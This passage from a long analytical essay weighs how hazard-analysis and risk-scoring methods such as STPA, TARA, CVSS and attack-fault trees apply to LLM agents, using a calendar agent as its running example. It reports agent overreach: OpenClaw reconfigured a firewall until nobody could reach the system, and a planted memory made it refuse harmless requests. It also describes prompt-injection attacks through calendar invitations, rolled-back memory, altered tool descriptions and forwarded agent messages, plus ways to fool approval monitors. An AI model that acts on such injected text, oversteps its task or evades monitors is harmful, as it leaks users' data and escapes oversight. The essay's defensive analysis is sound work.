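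These differences weaken Hardy's remedy. The user has authorized the agent to read the calendar and to send email, so the agent could present the right token for each step of the leak. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from a language model. He passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the calendar agent could not send the user's events anywhere after reading a stranger's invitation, but it also could not finish the edit the user had asked for.

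Forbidding the agent to follow outside instructions would also be too strict. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cooking assistant whose user tells it to follow a recipe from a website. The instruction "Bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source, but the assistant should follow it. They therefore count an outside instruction as an injection only if the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

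Examples from Siu and colleagues show how hard this distinction is to make. In one, the recipe page also tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, but their formal definition of a secure action would allow it, because the definition accepts an outside instruction whenever the action serves the user's objective, and buying the ingredients does. Since the definition already requires every action to serve the objective, its condition about sources excludes no additional actions.

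The calendar agent has the same difficulty. Suppose two meetings clash and one invitation asks the agent to move the other meeting. Moving it would resolve the clash, as the user wanted, but would let a stranger decide which meeting matters more. Hazard analysis helps here because an analyst can write a constraint that reserves this choice for the user. However, someone has to identify each such choice, because the general definition does not specify them.

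### A guard that reads the same text

Industrial engineers separate a safety function from the controller it guards so that one fault does not disable both. Natanz shows that separate equipment may not be enough. The plant had a dedicated protection system, and the first Stuxnet attack used that system to cause damage. The alarms did not sound because they received the same replayed readings as everything else.

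A refusal trained into a language model lacks even this limited separation, because it is part of the controller and the text that redirects the agent can also affect whether the agent refuses. A second model that checks the agent's actions is a separate program, but if it reads the same invitation, the attacker can write text to influence both. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) uses the phrase "one monitor counted three times" for three judges that all read one document.

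Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports correlated errors among language models from different vendors used to judge agents' actions. Fixed rules cannot be persuaded as a model can, but the paper cites a rule layer that missed 52.9% of the cases it should have caught.

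*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about blaming the safeguards. It compares seven defences against jailbreaks, each attacked separately. The harmful requests that got past any two defences overlapped no more than those that succeeded in two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Some requests may be easier to get through than others, whichever defence is in place.

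The overlap still matters to anyone who stacks defences. In the 15 pairs without a model that blocked almost everything, the correlation ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, where 0 means independent failures and 1 means that both defences always fail together. If two defences each fail on 10% of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. The result is the same whether the correlation comes from the defences or from the requests.

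STPA does not multiply probabilities, so it avoids this mistake. An analyst who draws the monitor as a controller with its own feedback will see that the invitation feeds both the monitor and the agent. But a diagram of the running system leaves out training, so it does not show that two models with separate inputs may have learned the same weaknesses. To find that cause, the analyst would have to include the companies that train the models.

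### Memory, messages and new tools

Some agents store what they read and act on it days later. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, planted an invented policy in the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that takes requests by instant message and can run commands on a computer. In later sessions, the agent cited the policy and refused harmless requests. A control structure can represent this if the analyst draws memory as a source of feedback and asks who could have written to it and when.

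A harder attack uses no malicious text. In *ELEPHANTAGENT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a memory file that approved an outside code-review service. An updated version withdrew the approval for confidential work. When they restored the old file, the agent sent confidential code to the service in all ten trials. Four of five existing defences failed in every trial, and the fifth failed in seven out of ten.

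This resembles Stuxnet's replay of 21 seconds of readings. The data are genuine but out of date, so the agent's process model is wrong, and STPA covers this case well. The remedy also depends on an independent check, because a signature stored beside the memory is rolled back with it. Jin and colleagues therefore kept a record of the latest valid state on separate protected hardware. The agent that checked its memory against this record resisted every attempt.

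Messages between agents create another path. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks one agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and an email in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service accepts the finance agent's valid credentials, so every credential check works as designed. STPA suits such interaction failures, and an analyst who treats each handover as a command would ask what the finance agent needs to know before it pays. However, Barrett and colleagues say their own framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents.

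New tools can make a finished analysis wrong, as the new permission did with Hardy's compiler. Jin and colleagues tested an attack in which an outside provider changed a tool's description after the user had approved it, adding a hidden instruction to copy internal notes into the tool's input. The unprotected agent leaked the notes in five of ten trials. A defence that blocked any change to an approved description stopped this attack completely, although it had failed against the restored memory.

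An analyst cannot assess a tool that does not exist yet, but can treat adding tools as a command that needs its own constraints. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a hazard of this kind in an STPA of advanced AI, namely that safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Identifying that hazard gives a company a reason to repeat its analysis after a change, but not a way to predict what the new analysis will find.

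### Agents without a fixed job

The calendar agent's job is deliberately narrow, but OpenClaw has no such limits. Deng and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed reasonable after the one before, and no attacker was involved.

An analyst could have listed the resulting hazard in advance, since "the owner cannot reach the computer" is an obvious state to forbid. The commands are harder to analyze. The calendar agent can send an email or change an event, and a team can work through the contexts in which either would be dangerous. An agent that can run any program has, in effect, one command with unlimited contents. The four types of unsafe control action still apply to it, but they no longer divide the analysis into manageable parts.

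Barrett and colleagues limit their use of STPA in similar ways. They have not yet fully addressed systems that modify themselves or lack a single controller, and they leave open whether the framework could apply to AI with general or superhuman abilities. They also exclude the question of whether an AI's goals match its users' goals. Their method assumes that people can still state the system's safe limits.

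### Are the existing causes enough?

The best defence of STPA is that its causes suffice if the analyst draws every text channel as a possible command channel. This is right as far as representation goes, because all three attacks have a place in the loop, as do planted memories and forged messages. Yu and colleagues' data-flow diagrams can help an analyst find the channels. The problem of data turning into commands is also not new. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program so much data that the computer runs some of it as instructions.

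Programmers can repair a buffer overflow, however, and then draw the channel as data again. With a language model, text in the channel can still act as instructions, so the analyst has to assume that anyone whose text reaches the agent may be able to trigger any command it can give. This assumption is useful for the calendar agent, because the analyst then only has to ask what a stranger could do with three tools. For an agent with full access to a computer, it makes every command a potential attack, and the diagram no longer helps a designer decide which safeguards to build first.

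STPA has always included human controllers such as pilots, even though nobody can write down their control algorithms. It handles them with training and procedures, and with equipment that limits the effect of a bad decision. This precedent weakens the objection that a language model's behaviour is too unspecified to constrain because nobody can write down its algorithm. But the comparison is imperfect, because an attacker can try thousands of messages on a copy of the model and keep the one that works, which is impossible with a pilot.

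The objection therefore holds against constraints that rely on the model's judgement, such as a rule that the agent must ignore instructions in invitations, because an analyst cannot show that the agent will follow them. Constraints on the tools avoid this problem. An example is the fixed message that can hold only a meeting's old and new times. There is far less room for such limits when an agent has to write and run its own programs, because users want it to be free to choose its commands.

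## Can a likelihood be assigned to manipulation?

A developer who cannot restrict every tool has to decide which attacks to guard against first, and that usually depends on how likely each one is. Safety engineers estimate how often parts fail. Automotive security engineers rate how much effort an attack would take, and red teams count how often their attacks work. Analysts who use STPA consider the worst case and leave probabilities out.

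The developer could estimate a failure rate for the calendar agent's accidental email to Bob by replaying several thousand ordinary requests and counting the leaks. The malicious invitation is different because a person decides whether to send it, and will probably send more if the first one works. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of tree-shaped security models, describes how Brooke and Paige adapted fault trees to security in 2003. They found it "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events" and recommended using the trees to study how a system fails.

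### Rating the attacker's effort

TARA, the car industry's security analysis, avoids the question of how often someone will attack. It rates the feasibility of an attack as very low, low, medium or high. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three examples of how to do this. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare them:

- The attack-vector method considers only where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, and one that requires physical access rates very low.
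- The CVSS method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale for software weaknesses. It combines the attacker's position with the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something.
- The attack-potential method adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
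| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

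Breier and Hou object that the first two methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, so an attack on an open debugging port is rated the same as one on a key inside a hardened chip. For prompt injection, the attack-vector method would have the opposite bias. It would rate an invitation high because it arrives over the network, however often the model obeys hidden instructions.

The attack-potential method can separate easy attacks from hard ones, but the rating depends heavily on who the attacker is and what they already know. Breier and Hou show that one hardware attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check, can receive any of the four ratings. The first attacker needs weeks or months to find the right position and timing, but once someone publishes the procedure, later attackers need only the instructions and the equipment.

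Someone who copies a prompt injection attack doesn't even need special equipment. Suppose an expert takes six months to find wording that gets past a well-defended calendar agent. The attack scores 17 points for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 23 means low feasibility. If a stranger then copies the same wording from a blog post and uses it on the same agent, the attack scores 0, which means high feasibility.

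Smart card evaluators deal with this by rating the discovery of an attack separately from its reuse on another card. According to Breier and Hou, ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. They also cite industry complaints that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted the car industry's analysis to users of Google's Gemini assistants. These assistants can read a user's email and calendar, open phone apps and control home appliances. The attacker in the study is not an expert in attacking AI models and needs only the victim's email address. Most of the attacks hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and those instructions took effect after the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings.

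The researchers rated each threat's impact in four areas, on a scale from negligible to critical, and used the worst of the four ratings:

| Area | Example of minor impact | Example of critical impact |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | A loss under $100 | A loss over $10,000 |
| Operational | A deleted meeting that the user can easily reschedule | The attacker takes over the user's account |
| Safety | The user sees disinformation | Someone hijacks the user's car on the road |
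| Privacy | Photos leak that were already on a social network | Emails or passwords leak, or the attacker records the user live |

They then rated how practical each attack was by giving six factors between 0 and 3 points. Here, unlike in the standard's own scale, more points mean an easier attack:

| Factor | 3 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | Tools that only organised attackers own, such as spyware |
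| Expertise | A layman | A group of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Nothing beyond public information | How the assistant works internally |
| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year |
| User interaction | None | Extensive, such as typing in personal details |

The average of the six gives the likelihood. Below 0.6 an attack is very unlikely, and from there the labels change at 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 to moderately likely, likely and very likely. A matrix combines likelihood with impact. The researchers rated every threat before and after a set of mitigations:

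| Risk before | Threats | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows at home, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching lights on or off, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
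| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. The table's first three rows contain 10 of 14 threats, or 71%. The published figure fits 11 of 15, which is the result if video streaming counts twice, once for the test by invitation and once for the test by email. This discrepancy matters less than the fact that two of the 14 scenarios are not new demonstrations. An earlier researcher had already shown the disinformation attack, and the paper describes the worm as a possible extension.

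The percentage also depends on which outcomes the researchers chose to list. Thirteen of the threats have the same likelihood rating, "very likely", because they begin in nearly the same way. Adding ten more kinds of spam to the list would have lowered the share of serious threats without any change in Gemini.

### The invitation that opened a window

In one of the demonstrations, the title of an invitation contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks" and then open the window. When the user asked about the week's events, the calendar component returned this title along with those of the other events. Google had designed the system so that only a central model could start other components, but that model reads what each component returns, so it read the instruction. When the user thanked Gemini, it called the component that controls home devices,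 and the window opened.

The scores can be checked against the study's own rules:

| Factor | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the safeguards work) |
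| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| **Average** | **2.5, very likely** | **1.17, unlikely** |

The impact is critical, so the matrix gives a critical risk before mitigation and a medium risk after it, as reported. The critical rating comes from privacy, because someone could photograph the user through the open window. The researchers rated the danger of burglary as severe. An analyst who found the photography scenario far-fetched would therefore rate the impact as severe, and the initial risk would drop to very high.

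The lower rating could easily change, because the average of 1.17 is just under the limit of 1.2. If an attacker needed three weeks of preparation instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33 and the risk would go from medium to high. If the expert published the wording, anyone could copy it, and the average would return to at least 2.5.

The lower scores are the researchers' estimates, not measurements, of what an attacker would need to defeat five proposed safeguards, including isolating the components from one another and asking the user to confirm certain actions. In response to the study, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It reported that internal tests had confirmed the effect of these measures.

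In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack through a calendar invitation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), a carefully worded prompt in the description field could bypass the calendar's privacy controls and extract meeting data. Android Authority reports that the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the earlier study, and that Google has since blocked it. The attack doesn't prove the "unlikely" rating wrong, partly because Google's measures differed from the proposed set. But such a rating would be hard to disprove with any evidence, because "unlikely" doesn't specify a number of attacks per year.

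The score is a poor substitute for a probability for two reasons. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeys the hidden instruction, so a model that obeyed once in a thousand attempts could score the same as one that always obeyed. Averaging also lets an easy requirement offset an impossible one. An attack that needed secret details of the assistant's design but was otherwise effortless would average 2.5, the same as the window attack, even if no outsider could obtain those details.

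### One attempt and a hundred

Red teams do measure how often a model gives way, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. If an agent resists 99% of malicious invitations (p = 1%) and an attacker sends 100 of them, this chance is about 37%. The agent therefore has about a 63% chance of leaking the appointment at least once.

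Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. Gray Swan measured a 4.7% success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were about 34% and 63%. One likely reason is that some targets are much harder to manipulate than others. Suppose invitations never manipulate half of all calendar agents and manipulate the other half 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but a hundred invitations have only a 43% chance of manipulating a randomly chosen agent, because half of the agents are immune.

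Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees how the agent replied to one invitation can improve the next, so p rises with each attempt and the formula's result is too low. Defenders can also learn, for example by blocking a sender after the third suspicious invitation. The formula is a useful warning that a low success rate per attempt does not mean the agent is safe, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on a persistent attacker's chance of success.

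Dependence between victims matters even more. Suppose 10,000 people use the same calendar agent, and an attacker sends each of them one invitation with a 1% chance of working. If the outcomes are independent, about 100 appointments leak. If all copies of the agent react identically, there is a 1% chance that 10,000 appointments leak and a 99% chance that none do. The average is 100 in both cases, but the second could be a disaster.

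The attacker can also test texts before the attack. Breier and Hou describe attackers who buy a spare car part of the right type and experiment on it without any time limit. An attacker targeting an AI agent can do the same with an ordinary user account. If the attacker tests a hundred different texts, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of finding a usable one is again 63%. In the extreme case where a text that works once works on every copy, the expected number of leaks rises from 100 to about 6,300. Nassi and colleagues note that reaching more victims takes almost no extra effort, because the attacker only has to send more invitations.

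Real agents fall in between. They have different users, calendars and settings, and the same model can respond differently to the same text between runs. A developer can also change every copy of the model at once, which may end an attack faster than a car maker could recall its cars.

### Trees that combine faults and attacks

An attack-fault tree traces a loss back to both accidents and attacks. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, gives the example of a bank robbery, which requires a disabled alarm and an open vault. Hacking the alarm disables it, and so does a power failure, whether accidental or caused by sabotage. A robber can crack the vault, or an employee can leave it open. An AND gate in the tree requires all the events below it, and an OR gate requires at least one.

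A tree for the calendar agent could look like this, with invented daily probabilities:

- **Private details reach a stranger** (AND)
  - **The agent drafts an email that discloses them** (OR)
    - The agent makes a mistake: 0.001
    - An injection succeeds: 0.01
  - **The user wrongly approves the email**: 0.05

If the events are independent, the OR gate gives 0.001 + 0.01 − (0.001 × 0.01), or about 0.011. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a daily probability of about 0.00055. The approval step appears to stop 95% of the leaks, so the tree seems to justify relying on it.

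But the attacker may also influence the approval. The injected text could make the agent describe the email as "confirmation to the meeting organiser" and place the list of appointments below the visible part of the screen. Suppose users then approve 80% of the malicious emails but only 5% of the accidental ones. The daily probability of a leak becomes 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from the attack plus about 0.00005 from the accident, roughly 15 times the previous total. If days were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would rise from 18% to 95%.

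The first calculation was wrong because it used a single approval rate for both accidental and malicious emails. No component became less reliable in the second. An analyst can correct the tree by giving the two kinds of email separate approval rates, but only after noticing that the injected text reaches the approval screen. A control structure would show this path if the analyst had drawn it, but the calculation does not.

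*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 modelling methods and found that the tree-based ones treat their basic events as statistically independent. None of the 14 had introduced new constructs for interactions between safety and security. The paper suggests Bayesian networks as a more flexible option, because an event's probability can depend on its causes. Such a network would hold both approval rates, 5% and 80%, in one table, but someone would still have to supply the 80%.

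Kolb and colleagues also found that fault trees and attack trees calculate an OR gate differently. Fault trees combine the probabilities, as above, because any of several faults may occur. Attack trees use only the highest probability, on the assumption that the attacker chooses the route most likely to succeed. The two rules give nearly the same result for the calendar agent, 0.011 and 0.01, but for two routes that each succeed half the time they give 0.75 and 0.5.

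Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives each failure a probability and each attack a cost, then finds the highest chance of success for each budget. This avoids assigning probabilities to an attacker's choices. In a small example, a system has two components. Each fails with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker can strike each at a cost of 10. The system goes down if at least one component both fails and is attacked.

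An attacker who must act before seeing any failures can spend 10 for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who sees the failures first can wait and strike only a component that has failed, which gives a 75% chance for at most 10. The average cost is 7.5, because the attacker spends nothing when neither component fails. Seeing failures first therefore raises the chance of success as much as doubling the budget would. Someone targeting the calendar agent might gain a similar advantage from an automatic reply saying that the user is travelling and reading messages on a phone, where careless approvals are more likely.

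Assigning costs to attacks works better for a burglar with a limited budget than for an attacker who sends invitations, because each extra invitation costs almost nothing. The main expense is finding text that works, and later attackers can avoid it by copying that text. The method also keeps each failure probability fixed whatever the attacker does, so the analyst would still have to separate the two approval rates by hand.

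### A healthcare assistant scored with CVSS

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack-defence trees, which show both attacks and safeguards, to a model of a healthcare assistant. In the assistant, a language model answers questions from patients and clinicians, and a coordinating program, the orchestrator, gives it access to health records and outside services such as translators. The trees cover three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, stealing health records, and blocking access to them.

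Each path starts with preconditions, such as a stolen account, and continues with the attack itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi matched most steps to publicly recorded software vulnerabilities and took over their CVSS ratings. The exploitability of a step is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent the attacker's position, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether it needs user interaction. A simple attack over the network that requires neither privileges nor user interaction gets the maximum score of 3.89. At an OR gate, the path takes the highest score, because the attacker picks the easiest route. Where several steps must all succeed, the path takes the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The analysis counts impact only once, at the goal.

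For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the tree has five ways to gain control of the prompts:

| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Malware on the user's machine | 3.89 |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 |
| Interception of the web session | 2.22 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 |

The highest is 3.89, and the injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Adding 3.60 for the impact and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, which CVSS classes as high. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the path with four sets of defences:

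| Defences | Exploitability | Overall score | Cost (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect the user's machine | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Only add guardrails to the prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The table helps show where money would be wasted. Protecting only one entry point achieves little because the attacker can use the next easiest one. Guardrails alone are cheap and achieve more than half of the possible reduction in the score. Human approval is the most expensive measure and does not lower the score further once the entry points are secure, though Nagaraja and Bahsi still value it as a last safeguard for important actions.

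The trees also show choke points that many attacks have to pass through. Weak authentication and prompt injection appear under all three goals. All seven ways of blocking access to records start from the same five weaknesses, including missing limits on the number of requests. Fixing one shared weakness may still not be enough. For example, better authentication alone would leave the scores for blocked access unchanged, because the open input interfaces are just as easy to exploit.

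The scores distinguish poorly between attacks, with 13 of the 15 main branches in the three trees scoring exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the coarse scale and to their choice to score severe network attacks before any defences are in place. They advise using the scores to compare defences and warn against treating equal scores as equal risks. They also acknowledge that this version of CVSS cannot express some problems of language models, such as agents that call each other in endless loops.

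The tree is questionable for indirect prompt injection. It makes both direct and indirect injection depend on one of the five ways in, but the stranger who sends the calendar agent an invitation needs none of them. For this agent, protecting all five would leave the exploitability at 3.89 instead of lowering it to 1.62. Guardrails would still reduce it to 2.22, and human approval, which looked redundant in the healthcare study, would reduce it further to 1.62.

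CVSS can't show how large that difference is. It lowers the exploitability score by 27% when an attack requires a user to act, whether users approve 5% or 80% of malicious emails. The rule for combining complexity ratings is also flawed. If at least half of the ways in are complex, the method treats the injection that follows as complex too. With one simple way in, the injection is rated 3.89. Adding a second, complex way in lowers the rating to 2.22, even though an extra option can't make the attack harder.

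*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a companion analysis of the same assistant, instead rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. This is simpler and makes the role of judgement obvious. But an easy attack with minor effects (5 × 2) and an unlikely one that threatens lives (2 × 5) both score 10, so the product hides a difference that would matter to a hospital.

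### Which decisions the numbers can support

The developer of the calendar agent needs different kinds of numbers for different decisions. Measured success rates are the best guide for choosing between two models, provided that both face the same attacks and the same number of attempts. An effort rating is good enough for deciding which of thirty possible attacks to test first. The rating should assume an attacker who already has a working text, because after publication others can reuse the text without repeating the first attacker's months of work.

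A tree can help the developer decide whether to rely on the approval step. Its result of 0.00055 is an unreliable forecast, but the increase to 0.008 shows which assumption matters most. The developer could test that assumption by showing volunteers approval requests written by an attacker and counting how many they accept.

Other decisions don't require a likelihood. If the agent can do its job without ever putting one event's details into an email about another, the developer can forbid the agent from doing so. STPA is strongest here, since the leak is unacceptable at any plausible rate and the restriction barely limits the agent. The method is less helpful when each restriction makes the agent less useful, because a list of worst cases doesn't show which restriction is worth the lost usefulness. HARA's exposure ratings don't help here either, because an attacker can choose when to attack.

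None of these methods can support the kind of claim that safety engineers make about hardware. Suppose a company's users received a million malicious invitations a year, and the company wanted to promise that at most one of them would cause a leak. If a red team sent 100 invitations and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To support the promise, the team would have to send about three million invitations without one succeeding. Those invitations would also have to resemble attacks that people will invent after the test, which nobody can sample.

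## What joint analysis has caught in vehicles and industrial plants

A hazard analysis can be useful without a reliable probability if it finds dangers people would otherwise miss. Joint analysis should mainly find interaction failures, in which a safety measure and a security measure each work as designed but combine badly. Researchers have tried joint methods on cars and industrial plants for well over a decade, so their case studies should contain such failures if the methods can find them.

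### Four relations between safety and security

Kolb and colleagues, following an earlier survey by Kriaa and colleagues, distinguish four ways safety and security can affect each other. The airbag and message examples in the table come from *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018), and the rest are illustrations.

| Relation | In a car | In the calendar agent |
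|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency: one requirement holds only if another does | An airbag is not safe if an intruder can easily fire it | Waiting for Bob's acceptance helps only if nobody else can enter it for him |
| Reinforcement: a measure for one purpose also serves the other | A code that proves who sent a message also reveals accidental corruption | A fixed message format prevents both accidental and malicious leaks |
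| Antagonism: a measure for one purpose harms the other | Doors should unlock after a crash but stay locked against thieves | Holding every email for approval prevents leaks, but Bob may hear too late that a meeting has moved |
| Independence: neither affects the other | A stronger seat belt does not change how well the car protects the driver's contacts | A louder reminder does not change how well the agent protects the mail password |

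Conditional dependency means that a bad security result should change the safety verdict. Nigam and colleagues describe counting how many of the reasons to doubt a safety claim engineers have ruled out, such as 25 of 60. A newly discovered attack that fires an airbag would add one doubt to the total. But the count gives every doubt the same weight, and an easy attack on an airbag should be enough on its own to reject the safety claim.

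The message example shows that reinforcement can work in only one direction. Many systems attach a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) to each message, a short number that lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. A message authentication code (MAC) also detects corruption, but calculating it requires a secret key. Nigam and colleagues point out that engineers who use a MAC can therefore drop the CRC. They can't use a CRC in place of a MAC, because an attacker who forges a message can calculate a matching CRC. Two teams that didn't consult each other would pay for both mechanisms, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

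Antagonism is more dangerous. Kolb and colleagues illustrate it with the same conflict as BSI, between fire safety and a locked door. They write it in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems. Let f = 1 mean that there is a fire, b = 1 that there is a burglary, and d = 1 that the door is open:

- f = 1 ⇒ d = 1
- b = 1 ⇒ d = 0

If a door must be open during a fire and shut during a burglary, the two rules conflict when both happen at once. The rules are consistent only if a fire and a burglary never coincide, an assumption Kolb and colleagues call unrealistic. A burglar can cause the conflict deliberately by setting off the fire alarm to release the lock. Similarly, a thief who could fake a crash signal might get a car to unlock.

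Independence is also easy to misjudge. Two events are statistically independent if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances. Two locks on one door may fail independently in this sense, yet they reinforce each other because each limits the harm when the other fails. Kolb and colleagues therefore count two events as independent only if neither reinforces the other. A team using only the statistical test might remove one lock without noticing how much the other depended on it.

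### A power grid, a turbine and a battery

Friedberg and colleagues tried STPA-SafeSec on a microgrid in synchronous islanding. Such a microgrid is a small section of a grid that generates its own power but stays in step with the main grid, because reconnecting it out of step can damage generators.

Interaction failures are plausible in such a system. A controller could push the island out of step by responding correctly to delayed or falsified measurements. A grid engineer would know what that does to a generator, and a security engineer would know how someone could delay the measurements. If they worked separately, each might identify only half of the scenario. A linked analysis could still find it if the grid engineer passed on the hazard and the security engineer looked for ways to cause it.

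A scenario on paper may be impossible on the real grid, where other equipment might disconnect the island first. *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (2023) proposes testing such scenarios by connecting STPA-SafeSec to the ERIGrid Holistic Test Description, a method for specifying experiments on power grids. Analysts would define losses, such as an interrupted supply or the wrong voltage, work out which threats could violate a safety constraint, and then design an experiment. The proposal came six years after STPA-SafeSec, which suggests that testing the method's results was not yet routine.

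In the gas turbine study, Khan, Madnick and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied a method based on STPA-Sec to a small power plant. According to MIT News' *Protecting our energy infrastructure from cyberattack*, they identified several vulnerabilities, including a reliance on software instead of mechanical devices to keep turbines from spinning out of control. A wrecked turbine may take months to replace, whereas operators can reset a tripped circuit breaker quickly.

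This comes close to an interaction failure. The software may be adequate against a worn part or a careless operator, but an intruder can reprogram it, unlike Leveson's mechanical limiter for centrifuges.

It is less clear that only a joint analysis would have found the problem. A security engineer who asked what the worst thing an attacker could do to a turbine was would probably have thought of overspeed, and then asked what prevents it. STPA-Sec helps by making analysts start with the worst outcome. Without it, a security team might spend its time on passwords and office computers, which matter less to the turbine. Anyone can verify part of the finding by checking whether the machine has a mechanical limiter, but only a test of the plant's network would show whether an attacker could reach the software.

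The usual example for SAHARA, the method of Macher and colleagues, is a car's battery management system. Safety and security are clearly linked there, because charging must stay within voltage and current limits and a forged message could cause the same damage as a faulty sensor.

SAHARA may miss some of these links because it passes information only from security to safety. Dürrwang, Braun and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancement of Automotive Penetration Testing with Threat Analyses Results*, criticise it for not using the hazards from the safety analysis to start its search for threats. Security engineers have to recognise that a threat could be dangerous before they pass it on. If nobody on the security team knows that a slightly wrong voltage reading can damage a battery, the threat may never reach the safety team. To show that SAHARA overcomes this, someone would have to compare its results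 with those of two ordinary analyses of the same battery by other people.

### From brake messages to software updates

FMVEA (Failure Modes, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) extends FMEA, an older safety method in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and with what effect. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues added threat modelling, so analysts also ask how someone could attack each part.

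FMEA, the older method, doesn't suit attacks well. Engineers usually rate a failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three numbers. If the loss of a brake message rates 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, the product is 30 out of a possible 1,000, which puts it low on the list. If an attacker can block the message at will, the 1 no longer applies, and an occurrence rating of 10 would raise the product to 300. Nigam and colleagues therefore advise security engineers to use FMEA's severity ratings and give little weight to its occurrence ratings.

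FMVEA covers both failures and attacks, but according to Dürrwang and colleagues, analysts identify them in parallel, with no exchange between safety and security. Analysts could therefore list "brake message lost" once as a failure and once as an attack, yet miss that the safeguard against the failure makes the attack easier. Putting the two lists in one document is useful for setting priorities but may reveal few interaction failures.

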